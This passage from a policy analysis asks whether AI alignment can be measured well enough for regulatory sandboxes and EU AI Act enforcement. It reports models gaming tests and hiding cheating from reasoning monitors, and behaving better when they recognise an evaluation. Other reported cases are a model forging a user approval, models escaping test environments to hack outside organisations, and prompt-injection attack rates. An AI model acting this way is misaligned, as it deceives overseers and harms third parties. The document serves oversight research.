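The second phase's main lesson about thresholds is that a change can be statistically detectable without being clinically important. If a hospital group checks a million passages before and after an update, a rise in unsupported passages from 1.10 to 1.15 percent is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it means only five more in 10,000. In a rare disease, a clinically important change can be hard to distinguish from chance. If a tool finds 36 of 40 affected patients one year and 32 of 40 the next, its detection rate has dropped from 90 to 80 percent, but chance could easily explain the drop. Eye2Gene, which helps diagnose inherited eye diseases, faces this problem, and genetic tests can't confirm the right answer for many of its patients.

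For a rare disease, an authority could investigate each missed patient instead of waiting for a reliable percentage. For a product with millions of results, it should decide in advance how large a change would matter to patients and ignore smaller ones. In both cases, good overall performance can hide poor performance in one group, so DeepX Health, which makes a tool for assessing skin lesions, examined how to monitor its results by skin tone.

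NHS England's Safe Summarisation, which drafts hospital discharge summaries, came closest to attaching a consequence to a measured result. Its plan for updates covers changes to the prompts, the reference data and the underlying AI model. A change can't go live unless the new version meets set thresholds for properties such as hallucination and completeness. The same metrics are used to monitor the product in daily use, so the hospital can compare a new version's test results with its real performance.

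Monitoring still lacks a good method for deciding which level of a metric should trigger action. In the pilot, the company Newton's Tree tracked chest X-ray software at two hospitals and found signs that clinicians at one of them relied on it too much, but the MHRA report describes no clear way to set such a threshold. Agreement between clinicians and the AI is especially ambiguous, as it was for NAV's advisers in Norway, because it rises both when the software is good and when nobody checks its output.

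An independent evaluation of the second phase found that participants valued the programme but wanted clearer guidance. The technical experts said that tests should last six to 12 months, but the engagement period had lasted six months.

### Singapore's paired testers

Singapore gives companies practical help with testing and lets them set the pass mark. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit set up by the government's digital regulator, began a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI in fields such as healthcare and finance with 16 specialist testing firms. In July 2025 the organisers turned the pilot into an ongoing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

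The pilot's main difficulties came before any scoring. General benchmarks were of little use for judging the risks of a particular product, so each pair first had to work out what could go wrong in its own setting. Suitable test data seldom existed, so testers had to create it, sometimes with AI. They also found AI judges useful only with careful design and human checks, which matches Philips's experience.

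Another lesson was to test the steps inside a product as well as its final answers. If the benefits chatbot gives wrong advice, it may have retrieved the wrong housing rule, or retrieved the right one and misread it. A test of the final answer scores both errors the same, but the developer needs to know which step to fix.

Singapore's approach suits companies that want evidence for their customers. It provides less information about pass marks, because the published lessons cover methods, not how many of the 17 products would have met a common standard. Companies that choose their own tests and face no consequence for a poor result also have little reason to choose hard tests.

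### The mental health round

On 23 November 2026 the MHRA opened applications for a further Airlock on AI for mental health, which it runs with NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the NHS. The charity Wellcome funds the wider programme. *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (MHRA, 2026) cites research in which 37 percent of adults had used a chatbot for help with their mental health or general wellbeing. Medical device rules apply only to chatbots with a medical purpose, so some of them may fall outside the MHRA's remit.

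The round has no results yet, and its products will be harder to measure than a tool that quotes guidelines. Testers can use the methods above to simulate users who mention suicide and count how often the chatbot fails to direct them to help. Other harms, such as growing dependence on the chatbot, may appear only over weeks of conversation. If one trial takes six weeks, a limit of 1 percent requires 299 such trials, with volunteers or with simulated users realistic enough to replace them.

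## Whether alignment can be measured well enough to decide compliance

A caseworker can spot a wrong answer about housing support, and a doctor can spot an invented symptom in a clinical note, but alignment is harder to score because it concerns what a system is trying to do as well as what it produces. AI developers nevertheless publish many alignment results in system cards, the reports on tests and known risks that they release with a model. Some results count recorded actions, such as attempts to get round a block, while others depend on a judgement about why the model acted. An authority can base a pass mark much more safely on recorded actions than on inferred motives.

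Two system cards from September 2026 contain unusually detailed figures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

### What testers can count

The table runs from the property that is easiest to observe to the hardest.

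| Criterion | A current test | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Instructions hidden in web pages or files tell the model to steal data or move money | Chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds | Astra 8.5%, Sol 27.0% |
| Staying within permissions | Office tasks with ambiguous instructions and chances to overstep | Share of tasks with an unauthorised or harmful outcome | Astra 3.0%, Sol 8.0% |
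| Honesty about its own actions | Comparison of the model's final report with the log of what it did | Share of training episodes with a clear contradiction | Mythos 5.1 0.18%, Opus 4.6 0.59% |
| Not gaming tasks | Coding tasks where the model could look for the answers | Share of training episodes in which cheating earned a reward | Mythos 5.1 0.06%, earlier Claude models 0.12 to 0.44% |
| Having no hidden aims | Past coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, replayed with the new model | Actions judged to be part of a wider misaligned plan | None in 54,218 tasks for Astra or Sol |

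A model's refusal score depends heavily on the attacker, even though anyone who reads an answer can see whether the model refused. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, hid malicious instructions in material that Fable 5.1 read while coding. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan's older attack program succeeded in 9.26 percent of attempts and a stronger one in 56.87 percent. An extra safeguard cut these rates to 2.05 and 12.80 percent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, states more generally that the success of such attacks varies with the assumed attacker, the number of attempts, the evaluator and the defences.

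Gray Swan's scores also mostly measured an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Fable 5.1's safeguards pass some requests to it. Opus 4.8 answered 95 percent of them in the first test and about 64 percent in the second. No attack succeeded on a request that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A pass mark for refusals therefore has to specify the attacker, the number of attempts and the exact combination of models and safeguards. It also needs a limit on unnecessary refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests among the models compared, but also the highest rate of helping with legitimate security work.

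Testers can use a record of a system's actions to check whether it kept to its permissions, such as the rule that the benefits chatbot must not file an application without consent. But two tests of much the same limit can give different results. OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target outside the permitted area. Astra never attacked that target, while Sol attacked it 55.4 percent of the time. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also gave Astra hard hacking exercises, in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. An authority that had seen only the first test could have concluded that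 Astra does not attack targets outside its task.

An average can also hide a fault that appears only in one situation. Anthropic screened Mythos 5.1's training episodes and found that the model misused login credentials, or tried to, in 0.43 percent of them. But when Anthropic gave the model a login screen and no password, it tried to guess one every time. The rate in training was presumably low because most tasks offered no such opportunity.

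To check whether a model is honest about its own actions, testers compare its report with the log. Anthropic built its classifier to flag only clear-cut contradictions, so the true rate is probably higher than 0.18 percent. A convincing false report can also mislead the tester. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) describes almost dismissing cheating flags on Anthropic's November model as grader errors because the model's explanations seemed honest. The numbers the model reported differed from those in its code.

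Gaming is harder to classify because the tester has to know which solutions the task allows. Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 1 in 1,700 training episodes, but Anthropic's classifier flagged attempts to find answers or hidden tests in roughly 1 in 5. Anthropic notes that whether an attempt is bad often depends on the context. An authority's choice between these two metrics would therefore determine whether it saw a nearly perfect model or a serious problem.

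Nobody can observe a hidden aim, so testers look for actions it might produce. In Anthropic's automated audit, one AI model probes another in about 4,100 simulated sessions, and a third scores the results on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on the chosen scenarios. That dependence makes them a poor basis for a pass mark. A model with a hidden aim might also deliberately do badly on some tests, for example to seem less dangerous than it is. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

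### Models that recognise the test

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, studied how models behave when they recognise an evaluation. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), the models often mentioned the evaluation in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. When the researchers removed the models' awareness of being evaluated, misbehaviour reliably increased. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the awareness themselves.

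Developers and evaluators have withheld some results because models recognised the tests. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's decision not to publish full results from three extreme scenarios, including blackmail, because Claude Haiku 4.5 so often recognised them as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested.

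Newer models more often mention or recognise that they are being tested. Apollo found explicit awareness of testing in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples and 27.7 percent of the older GPT-5.5's, with both models at the same high reasoning setting. The figure for Astra was 50.6 percent at its maximum setting. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

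Models can become aware that they are being tested without developers teaching them to. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that explicit awareness in OpenAI's o3 model rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent during training meant to improve its capabilities. Models can also reason about how a test will be marked. In an example OpenAI published, a model speculated that another AI would grade how believable its answer was.

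An experiment by peralice shows how much awareness of being tested could affect whether a model meets a pass mark. Peralice gave models a coding environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and tested the effect of adding a sentence to the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the sentence added, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. If the pass mark allowed at most 10 percent cheating, Fable 5.2 would pass with the sentence and fail without it. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

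Knowing how often a model recognises a test is not enough to correct its score. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines the card for Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2's twin. Anthropic inspected the model's internals and linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Cheema argues that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

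A hypothetical example shows why the missing estimate matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 audit conversations, and all 20 are among the 570 in which it does not notice the test. The measured rate is 2 percent. The true rate is 3.5 percent if, without noticing the test, the model would have misbehaved equally often in the other 430 conversations, and 45 percent if it would have misbehaved in all of them.

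OpenAI partly corrected for test awareness when it replayed its employees' past coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of tasks, and Sol's in 2.8 percent. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that test awareness explains all of Astra's improvement, but does not rule it out, because models do not always put their awareness into words, as Anthropic found with the earlier Mythos 5.

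Awareness of possibly being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In UK AISI's hacking exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it may have attacked outside targets because it thought nobody could be hurt. This only partly excuses the attacks, because in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then acted outside their limits.

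### Training towards the test

Suppose the sandbox plan contains the consent test described earlier, with 300 simulated cases in which the benefits chatbot must not file an application. A developer whose chatbot fails can train it on similar cases until it passes. The chatbot may learn to wait for consent, but its score would improve just as much if it only learned to recognise simulated claimants by their tidy sentences, which would make real claimants no safer.

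*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes research in which a monitor read coding agents' reasoning to detect cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, agents under strong pressure to score well kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it. The criterion, no visible intention to cheat, had stopped measuring whether the agents cheated.

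Fable 5.2's results fit this pattern, though they do not prove that training caused it. The model cheated in about 10 percent of runs on peralice's set of planted temptations, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5. But it also exploited flaws in an ordinary coding task not designed as a trap. The blogger provisionally concludes that Fable 5.2 overclaims and exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and that the improvement is mostly limited to one kind of temptation.

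Training can also damage alignment unintentionally. Some of the computer tasks on which Anthropic trained Mythos 5.1 showed a login screen but supplied no password, so the model earned rewards by guessing common ones. The habit carried over to new tasks. Anthropic then audited all its training environments of this type and found that about half rewarded cheating or left an easy way to cheat. An authority that sees only final test scores would miss this cause, so it should also ask what the developer rewarded during training.

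A developer can improve a score without any training by testing many versions and submitting the best. A chatbot that files without consent in 1 percent of cases has about a 5 percent chance of passing the 300-case test. If the developer tests 20 equally faulty versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 percent. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that companies can raise scores by re-running evaluations under different conditions, and complained that Astra's card did not give the number of questions in one test of false statements. The sandbox plan's limit on attempts should therefore cover every version, and the developer should report every run.

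### A change of setting

An authority might test one chatbot alone and then let an agency run 50 of them that share notes. Vaid tested whether behaviour stays the same after such a change in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a separate session of an AI model. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed that test, or report the fault.

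Some agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

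The difference between the first and third rows is much larger than any margin an authority would normally build into a pass mark. Even without teammates, 30 of 68 agents cheated when their instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents may have treated acceptance as permission, or they may have learned how to cheat from the record. Both probably contributed, since many agents copied even rejected cheats.

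The effect sometimes carried over to new work. In one experiment, among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. But in another experiment, with networks of 256 agents, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted, but it cheated in about 30 percent of runs on peralice's benchmark. The same model could therefore get a perfect score or a poor one, depending on which evaluation a regulator chose.

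Honest work could not succeed in Vaid's tasks, and in most experiments the researcher planted the first cheat, so the results do not show how often cheating spreads in ordinary use. They do show that an agent's score when tested alone may not apply when it works in a team. If several benefits chatbots share a log that marks every closed enquiry as a success, and one discourages claimants from asking for a caseworker, the others could copy it. The authority should test the chatbots with that log, and the agency should mark an enquiry as successful only after checking the advice. Vaid similarly recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

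### What a pass is worth

How much an authority can learn from a pass depends on how often misaligned models also pass. In an example with invented numbers, an authority tests 10,000 models, of which 5 percent are misaligned, and 99 percent of the aligned models pass.

| | If misaligned models pass 90% of the time | If misaligned models pass 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned models that pass | 9,405 | 9,405 |
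| Misaligned models that pass | 450 | 50 |
| Chance that a model that passed is misaligned | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Aligned models that fail | 95 | 95 |
| Misaligned models that fail | 50 | 450 |
| Chance that a model that failed is misaligned | 34% | 83% |

If misaligned models usually recognise the test and behave well, a pass lowers the authority's estimate of the probability that a model is misaligned only from 5 to 4.6 percent. If they usually fail, a pass lowers it to 0.5 percent. Aligned models pass at the same rate in both cases, so a developer cannot show that a test is informative by pointing out that aligned models pass it.

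A failure is more informative than a pass in both columns. Even when misaligned models hide well, a failure raises the estimated probability of misalignment from 5 to 34 percent. This is a good reason to investigate, though most models that fail in that column are aligned.

Adding tests helps only if they can miss misalignment for different reasons. Suppose a misaligned model has a 90 percent chance of passing each of ten tests, independently of the others. Passing all ten then lowers the estimated chance that a model is misaligned from 5 percent to 2 percent. But if the same 90 percent of misaligned models recognise all ten tests and pass them all, the estimate stays close to 5 percent. Tens of thousands of runs in similar simulations may therefore add less information than a few tests of a very different kind.

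Nobody knows how often a misaligned model would pass a real test. Researchers can roughly estimate this with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites such research as evidence that models can hide dangerous capabilities during evaluations. An authority could ask a testing firm to run its consent test on ten chatbots trained to file without permission only when there are no signs of monitoring. If eight pass, the authority should give very little weight to a pass by the real chatbot. If none pass, the test deserves more trust, though a fault that arises by accident may be harder to detect than one a researcher created.

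### Hidden tests and tests that change

Developers find it harder to train towards a test that did not exist during training. OpenAI created two of its permission tests after it had finished training Astra. In one, Astra never tried to get round a second AI model that had blocked a command, while Sol tried in 5 percent of runs. In the other, which used barriers such as "access denied" messages, Astra looked for a way round in 19 percent of runs and Sol in 64 percent. The second result shows that a new test can expose failures in a model that does well on other tests.

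Realistic material makes a test harder to recognise. When OpenAI replayed its employees' past tasks, a judge model asked to pick the real version from a pair chose Astra's simulated version 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The benefits agency could use past enquiries in the same way, within the limits on reusing personal data.

A hidden test is harder to challenge, and a rejected developer may fairly ask what went wrong. The authority can publish the questions after each round and write new ones for the next. New questions make scores from different years hard to compare, so the authority should run an older reference model on each new set, as OpenAI did with Sol.

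The authority can also measure directly how much the chatbot's behaviour depends on thinking it is being tested. It could run half the consent cases with a notice that they are a test and half without, and allow the failure rates to differ by no more than, say, two percentage points. Fable 5.2's rates in peralice's experiment differed by 27 points. A small difference is weaker evidence than a large one, because a model that recognises every case as a test would behave the same with or without the notice.

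### Looking inside the model

Researchers can sometimes identify and suppress patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to its belief that it is being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* describes a 2025 case in which Anthropic did this with a model that had shown almost no misalignment in tests, and misbehaviour increased. An authority could use this method to estimate how a model behaves when it does not believe it is being tested, which ordinary tests cannot show. But suppressing one pattern may also disturb others, so some of the extra misbehaviour could be a side effect.

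Internal readings can also help distinguish a mistake from a knowing breach. Anthropic found signs that Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions crossed a line as it took them. But testers cannot check how often such readings are wrong, because nobody has a verified account of a model's aims to compare them with. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a small developer building a benefits chatbot on another company's model usually lacks. The authority would then have to ask the model's maker.

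Reading the chain of thought is easier, but it is becoming less reliable. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning text, such as to avoid certain words. In reasoning of moderate length, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time and Sol 16.1 percent. When told not to think about a quiz question, Astra wrote about a sunlit desk and a mug in its reasoning and still answered correctly. A model with this much control could leave a bad intention out of its reasoning text, although OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

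OpenAI has promised to limit further losses in its ability to monitor models unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment. This could become a measurable criterion, but the promise does not specify the limit.

### Limits on incidents in live use

Live use avoids unrealistic test conditions because the claimants, shared records and pressure are real. A stopping rule like the one for the benefits office can set a limit on incidents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues for examining models throughout training, before release and during use, because monitoring can reveal patterns that earlier tests miss.

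The rates of misbehaviour in recent system cards are low but not negligible. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, 0.063 percent of Astra's runs were flagged for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval. At the same rate, a benefits chatbot that handles 10,000 conversations a month would have about six such incidents. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether caseworkers could undo the damage.

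A limit on incidents works only if someone finds them. Anthropic detected Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation the user had never written. A monitor that checked only whether the approval field contained text would have missed this. Anthropic also acknowledges that outside evaluators, rather than its internal evaluations, caught several recent incidents.

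The authority should therefore test the monitor as well as the chatbot. It could insert 100 fake violations into the log and count how many the monitor flags. If the monitor flags 80, four detected incidents suggest that about five occurred. This check also gives the developer less incentive to stay under the limit by monitoring less carefully.

An incident limit cannot protect the first person harmed, so it does not suit a single action that could expose every claimant's records. It suits mistakes that are common enough to count and mild enough to reverse, such as a wrongly filed application.

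### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It lets an authority combine several imperfect measurements without pretending that any one of them settles the matter. A safety case for the benefits chatbot could support the claim that 200 volunteers can use it for three months with little risk of a harmful application, through three steps:

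1. The chatbot seldom tries to file without consent. The evidence is a fresh consent test with and without a notice that it is a test.
2. If it tries, the agency's own computer blocks the application because it finds no consent record. The evidence is that the computer blocked all 1,000 invalid applications that testers sent it.
3. If the block fails, a caseworker notices within a day and withdraws the application. The evidence is an unannounced drill.

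The second step does not depend on the chatbot's aims, so it would still hold if the chatbot had recognised and gamed the consent test. The argument fails if the chatbot can write to the consent records. A reviewer should look for such connections between the steps before multiplying their probabilities.

Anthropic assesses misalignment risk in a similar way, with a set of claims and a core argument that it updates for new models. In September 2026 it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The change is evidence that a developer can revise such an argument in response to problems that no pass mark covers.

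But a safety case can hide a loose judgement behind a formal structure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2 but complains that Anthropic's decisions about risk categories are "ultimately … a function of vibes". For one biological threshold, he asks how high a number would have triggered it. A sandbox authority can deal with this by agreeing with the developer beforehand on which results would invalidate each step of the case.

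Independent review matters too, because the developer chooses the evidence. Anthropic used another of its models to compare a draft of the Mythos 5.1 assessment with internal discussions. The review found the draft accurate but noted that it included two further observations by outside partners only in aggregate. Anthropic said it needed the partners' permission to describe them and considered them less worrying than the incident it reported. An authority should have the right to see such evidence in confidence.

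### Which criteria could decide a case

A failed test can justify refusing to widen a trial more easily than a pass can justify allowing it.

| Criterion | Could a failure justify refusal? | Could a pass justify permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Yes, if testers can repeat the failure on the version that people will use | Only for the kinds of attack tested, with a limit on needless refusals |
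| Staying within permissions | Yes, if a log records the breach | Yes, for a small trial in which a separate system blocks breaches |
| Honesty about its own actions | Yes, if the log clearly contradicts the report | Only while someone keeps checking reports against logs |
| Not gaming tasks | Yes, after a person confirms that the rules forbade the shortcut | No |
| Having no hidden aims | Rarely, because the evidence is indirect | No |

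The authority should let the developer explain a failure, because simulations contain errors and a model may treat an obviously artificial situation as a game. But the developer should have to show that the cause can't occur in real use. Saying that the chatbot treated the claimants as fictional would not be enough, since it might treat real ones the same way.

Staying within permissions is the best candidate for a criterion that the authority can use to grant approval, because the authority does not have to rely on the chatbot alone. If the agency's computer blocks every application without a consent record, a good score on the consent test is a reason to expect that the chatbot will rarely try to submit one, and the block limits the harm if it tries more often. The approval should cover only the tested arrangement, so a developer that connects the chatbot to other agents or gives it access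 to new records should repeat the test.

The authority should consider audit scores, internal readings and rates of evaluation awareness, but should not set a pass mark for any of them. A maximum rate of explicit evaluation awareness would be particularly unwise, because a developer could meet it by training the model to stop mentioning tests it still recognises. The authority should instead ask for the rate and trust good results less when it is high. If a chatbot passes every consent test but mentions in half of them that the claimant seems invented, the authority could start with 20 volunteers instead of 200 and have a caseworker approve each application.

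## How far sandboxes can work for frontier systems

A sandbox trial assumes a defined purpose, limited exposure, reversible harm, a stable product and a supervisor who can judge it. The benefits chatbot suits a sandbox because it meets all five. It advises on one benefit, and 200 volunteers use it at one office. The agency can withdraw a wrongly filed application, the developer keeps the same version running throughout the trial, and caseworkers can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

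A chatbot built on a frontier model can still meet all five. They start to fail when a developer tests the frontier system itself, such as a general assistant or an agent that works on a computer for hours without help.

### Testing the five assumptions

A test needs a list of things the product should do. For housing support, the authority can draw 1,000 past enquiries from the agency's archive. A general assistant may help one user with a tax return and another with a search for security flaws, and no sample of 1,000 tasks represents everything people will ask of it. The developer and the authority can narrow the purpose for the trial, for instance to finding flaws in software the participants own, but then the results apply only to that use.

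Small trials miss rare failures, which add up when a frontier product has many users. If an assistant does something seriously harmful in one conversation out of a million, a trial with 10,000 conversations has about a 1 percent chance of showing the problem even once. A public version that handles 100 million conversations a day would do the same harm about 100 times a day. The users of most concern, such as people who want help with a cyberattack, are also unlikely to volunteer for a trial, so testers have to play that part themselves.

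Reversibility depends on what the system does and where it runs. Once an attacker learns of a security flaw that a model has found, nobody can undo the disclosure. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't switch off copies that other people run after it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) or a thief copies them.

Frontier products can also change before a sandbox trial ends. Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and released Fable 5.2 in November. A six-month trial that began with Fable 5.1 would have had about four months left when Fable 5.2 appeared. Developers may also give the same model new tools or let it share records with other agents, which in Vaid's experiments was enough to change its behaviour drastically.

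The last assumption is that the supervisor can judge the product. To judge whether a model's plan for a cyberattack would work, an authority needs security specialists, and a model that detects it is being tested may mislead even them. This is the easiest of the five problems to reduce with money, because an authority can hire experts, but money does much less to make a harm reversible.

### Risks inside the developer

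A sandbox plan normally concerns a product that someone wants to put on the market, but two incidents in the summer of 2026 happened before that stage, while developers were testing models internally. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did this to cheat on an evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Days later, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing.

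None of the four organisations had agreed to take part in a trial, so a cap on the number of volunteers would not have protected them. A pass mark for release would have come too late. The incidents also show that a test can itself be dangerous. An authority that demands more hacking exercises before release creates more occasions when a model might escape.

In principle, a sandbox could cover this stage, because Article 57 of the AI Act includes development and training as well as testing. As one criterion, the plan could require that an outside team try to break out of the test environment, and fail every time, before the developer lets a model attempt hacking exercises.

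Such a test can find mistakes but can't prove that the environment is secure enough. As in the consent test, 300 failed attempts rule out only success rates above about 1 percent. If a model tried to break out in each of 10,000 exercises, a rate just below that limit would mean almost 100 escapes. The team would need about 30,000 failed attempts to show a rate below 1 in 10,000, and even then the model might be better at breaking out than the team.

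The authority should therefore require a design that does not depend on a low failure rate, such as test computers with no physical connection to the internet. This makes some exercises less realistic, but testers can imitate the internet, much as the UK's AI Security Institute did when it tested Astra in a simulation. The plan could also require testers to halt all hacking exercises after any connection to an outside address, until an independent team has found the cause.

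### Systems, models and the EU-level sandbox

The AI Act distinguishes between AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A model becomes part of a system when a developer adds an interface and other components, as in a chat app. Sandboxes admit systems. Providers of the underlying models have separate duties, which the AI Office has had the power to enforce since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main duties. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address systemic risks, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological incidents, and loss of control.

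The July 2026 amendment lets the AI Office run a sandbox of its own. Under the new Article 57(3a), the office "may" establish one at Union level, whereas each member state must have a national sandbox. It would admit only AI systems covered by Article 75(1), for which the AI Office is now the sole supervisor. The European Union defines two groups there:

- AI systems based on a general-purpose AI model, where the same provider developed both the model and the system, or where the two providers belong to the same undertaking (in effect, the same corporate group).
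- AI systems that constitute a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act, or that such a service has built in.

The first group has four exceptions, which stay with national authorities:

- systems related to products under the EU product laws in Annex I, such as medical devices
- the critical infrastructure systems in point 2 of Annex III, such as safety components in the electricity supply
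- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions, as far as Article 74(6) covers them
- systems for the administration of justice

If a developer builds the benefits chatbot on another company's model, the chatbot falls outside both groups and the developer would apply to a national sandbox. If the model's maker built the chatbot itself, the AI Office would supervise it. ChatGPT and the Claude app belong to the first group because their providers also make the underlying models. Both are already on the market, so the Commission's December 2025 draft would have admitted them only if their providers planned a substantial modification.

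The priority rule does not fit these groups well. Small firms and small mid-caps come first, but few small firms train their own general-purpose models, so many of the firms with priority have no eligible system. The largest developers have eligible systems but no priority. The sandbox could suit a start-up that has trained a model for several European languages and wants to build a public service on it, which is probably closer to what legislators had in mind. A recital in the May 2026 compromise text, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives fostering innovation and the uptake of AI as the reason for the priority and does not mention dangerous models.

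The AI Office did not seem to have opened this sandbox by early December 2026. ERTICO, a European partnership for smart transport, expects it to launch during 2027. Even then, the office could not use it to impose conditions on an unwilling developer. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) notes that no provider has to use the sandbox.

It is also unclear what a frontier developer would gain. The protection from fines in Article 57 refers to infringements of the Act in general, but a separate article sets fines for model providers, and no authority has said whether the protection extends to those. Extending it would shield the companies whose mistakes could be the most serious. Without it, a large developer with its own lawyers and test department has little reason to join.

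### The first enforcement test

The AI Office has meanwhile used its ordinary powers. On 24 August 2026 it sent model providers its first formal requests for information and asked those with the most advanced models extra questions about systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, a Commission spokesman warned that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this remark as new in connection with specific incidents.

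OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports from Euronews that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The office's first requests to advanced developers covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 9 October, the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts held a special meeting on loss of control, according to the European Commission.

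The Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

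The main legal dispute is whether the Act applies inside a laboratory. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. Article 3(63) also excludes models used only for research before release from the definition of a general-purpose model. Lawyers have argued that the Act therefore doesn't cover the incidents, while people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

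The Commission's better argument is that the exclusion ends when a model reaches the market. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling it, the duty to assess and reduce its risks applied, and it would be odd if that duty did not cover laboratory tests. The Commission could also argue that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the tests arguably met that description once the models reached the internet. This seems weak, because the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these intrusions.

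This still leaves a gap for unreleased models, which may be a developer's most capable. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. A developer whose newest model escapes a month before release could have a good case that the Act did not yet apply to that model. Courts may eventually settle this question, but legislators could settle it more clearly.

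The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. In June, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Fortune later reported that another 38 people would join the office to monitor AI companies. These figures count different things, so they can't be added together. Even if the evaluation unit only followed six frontier developers, it would have six people per developer to cover every model, risk and incident.

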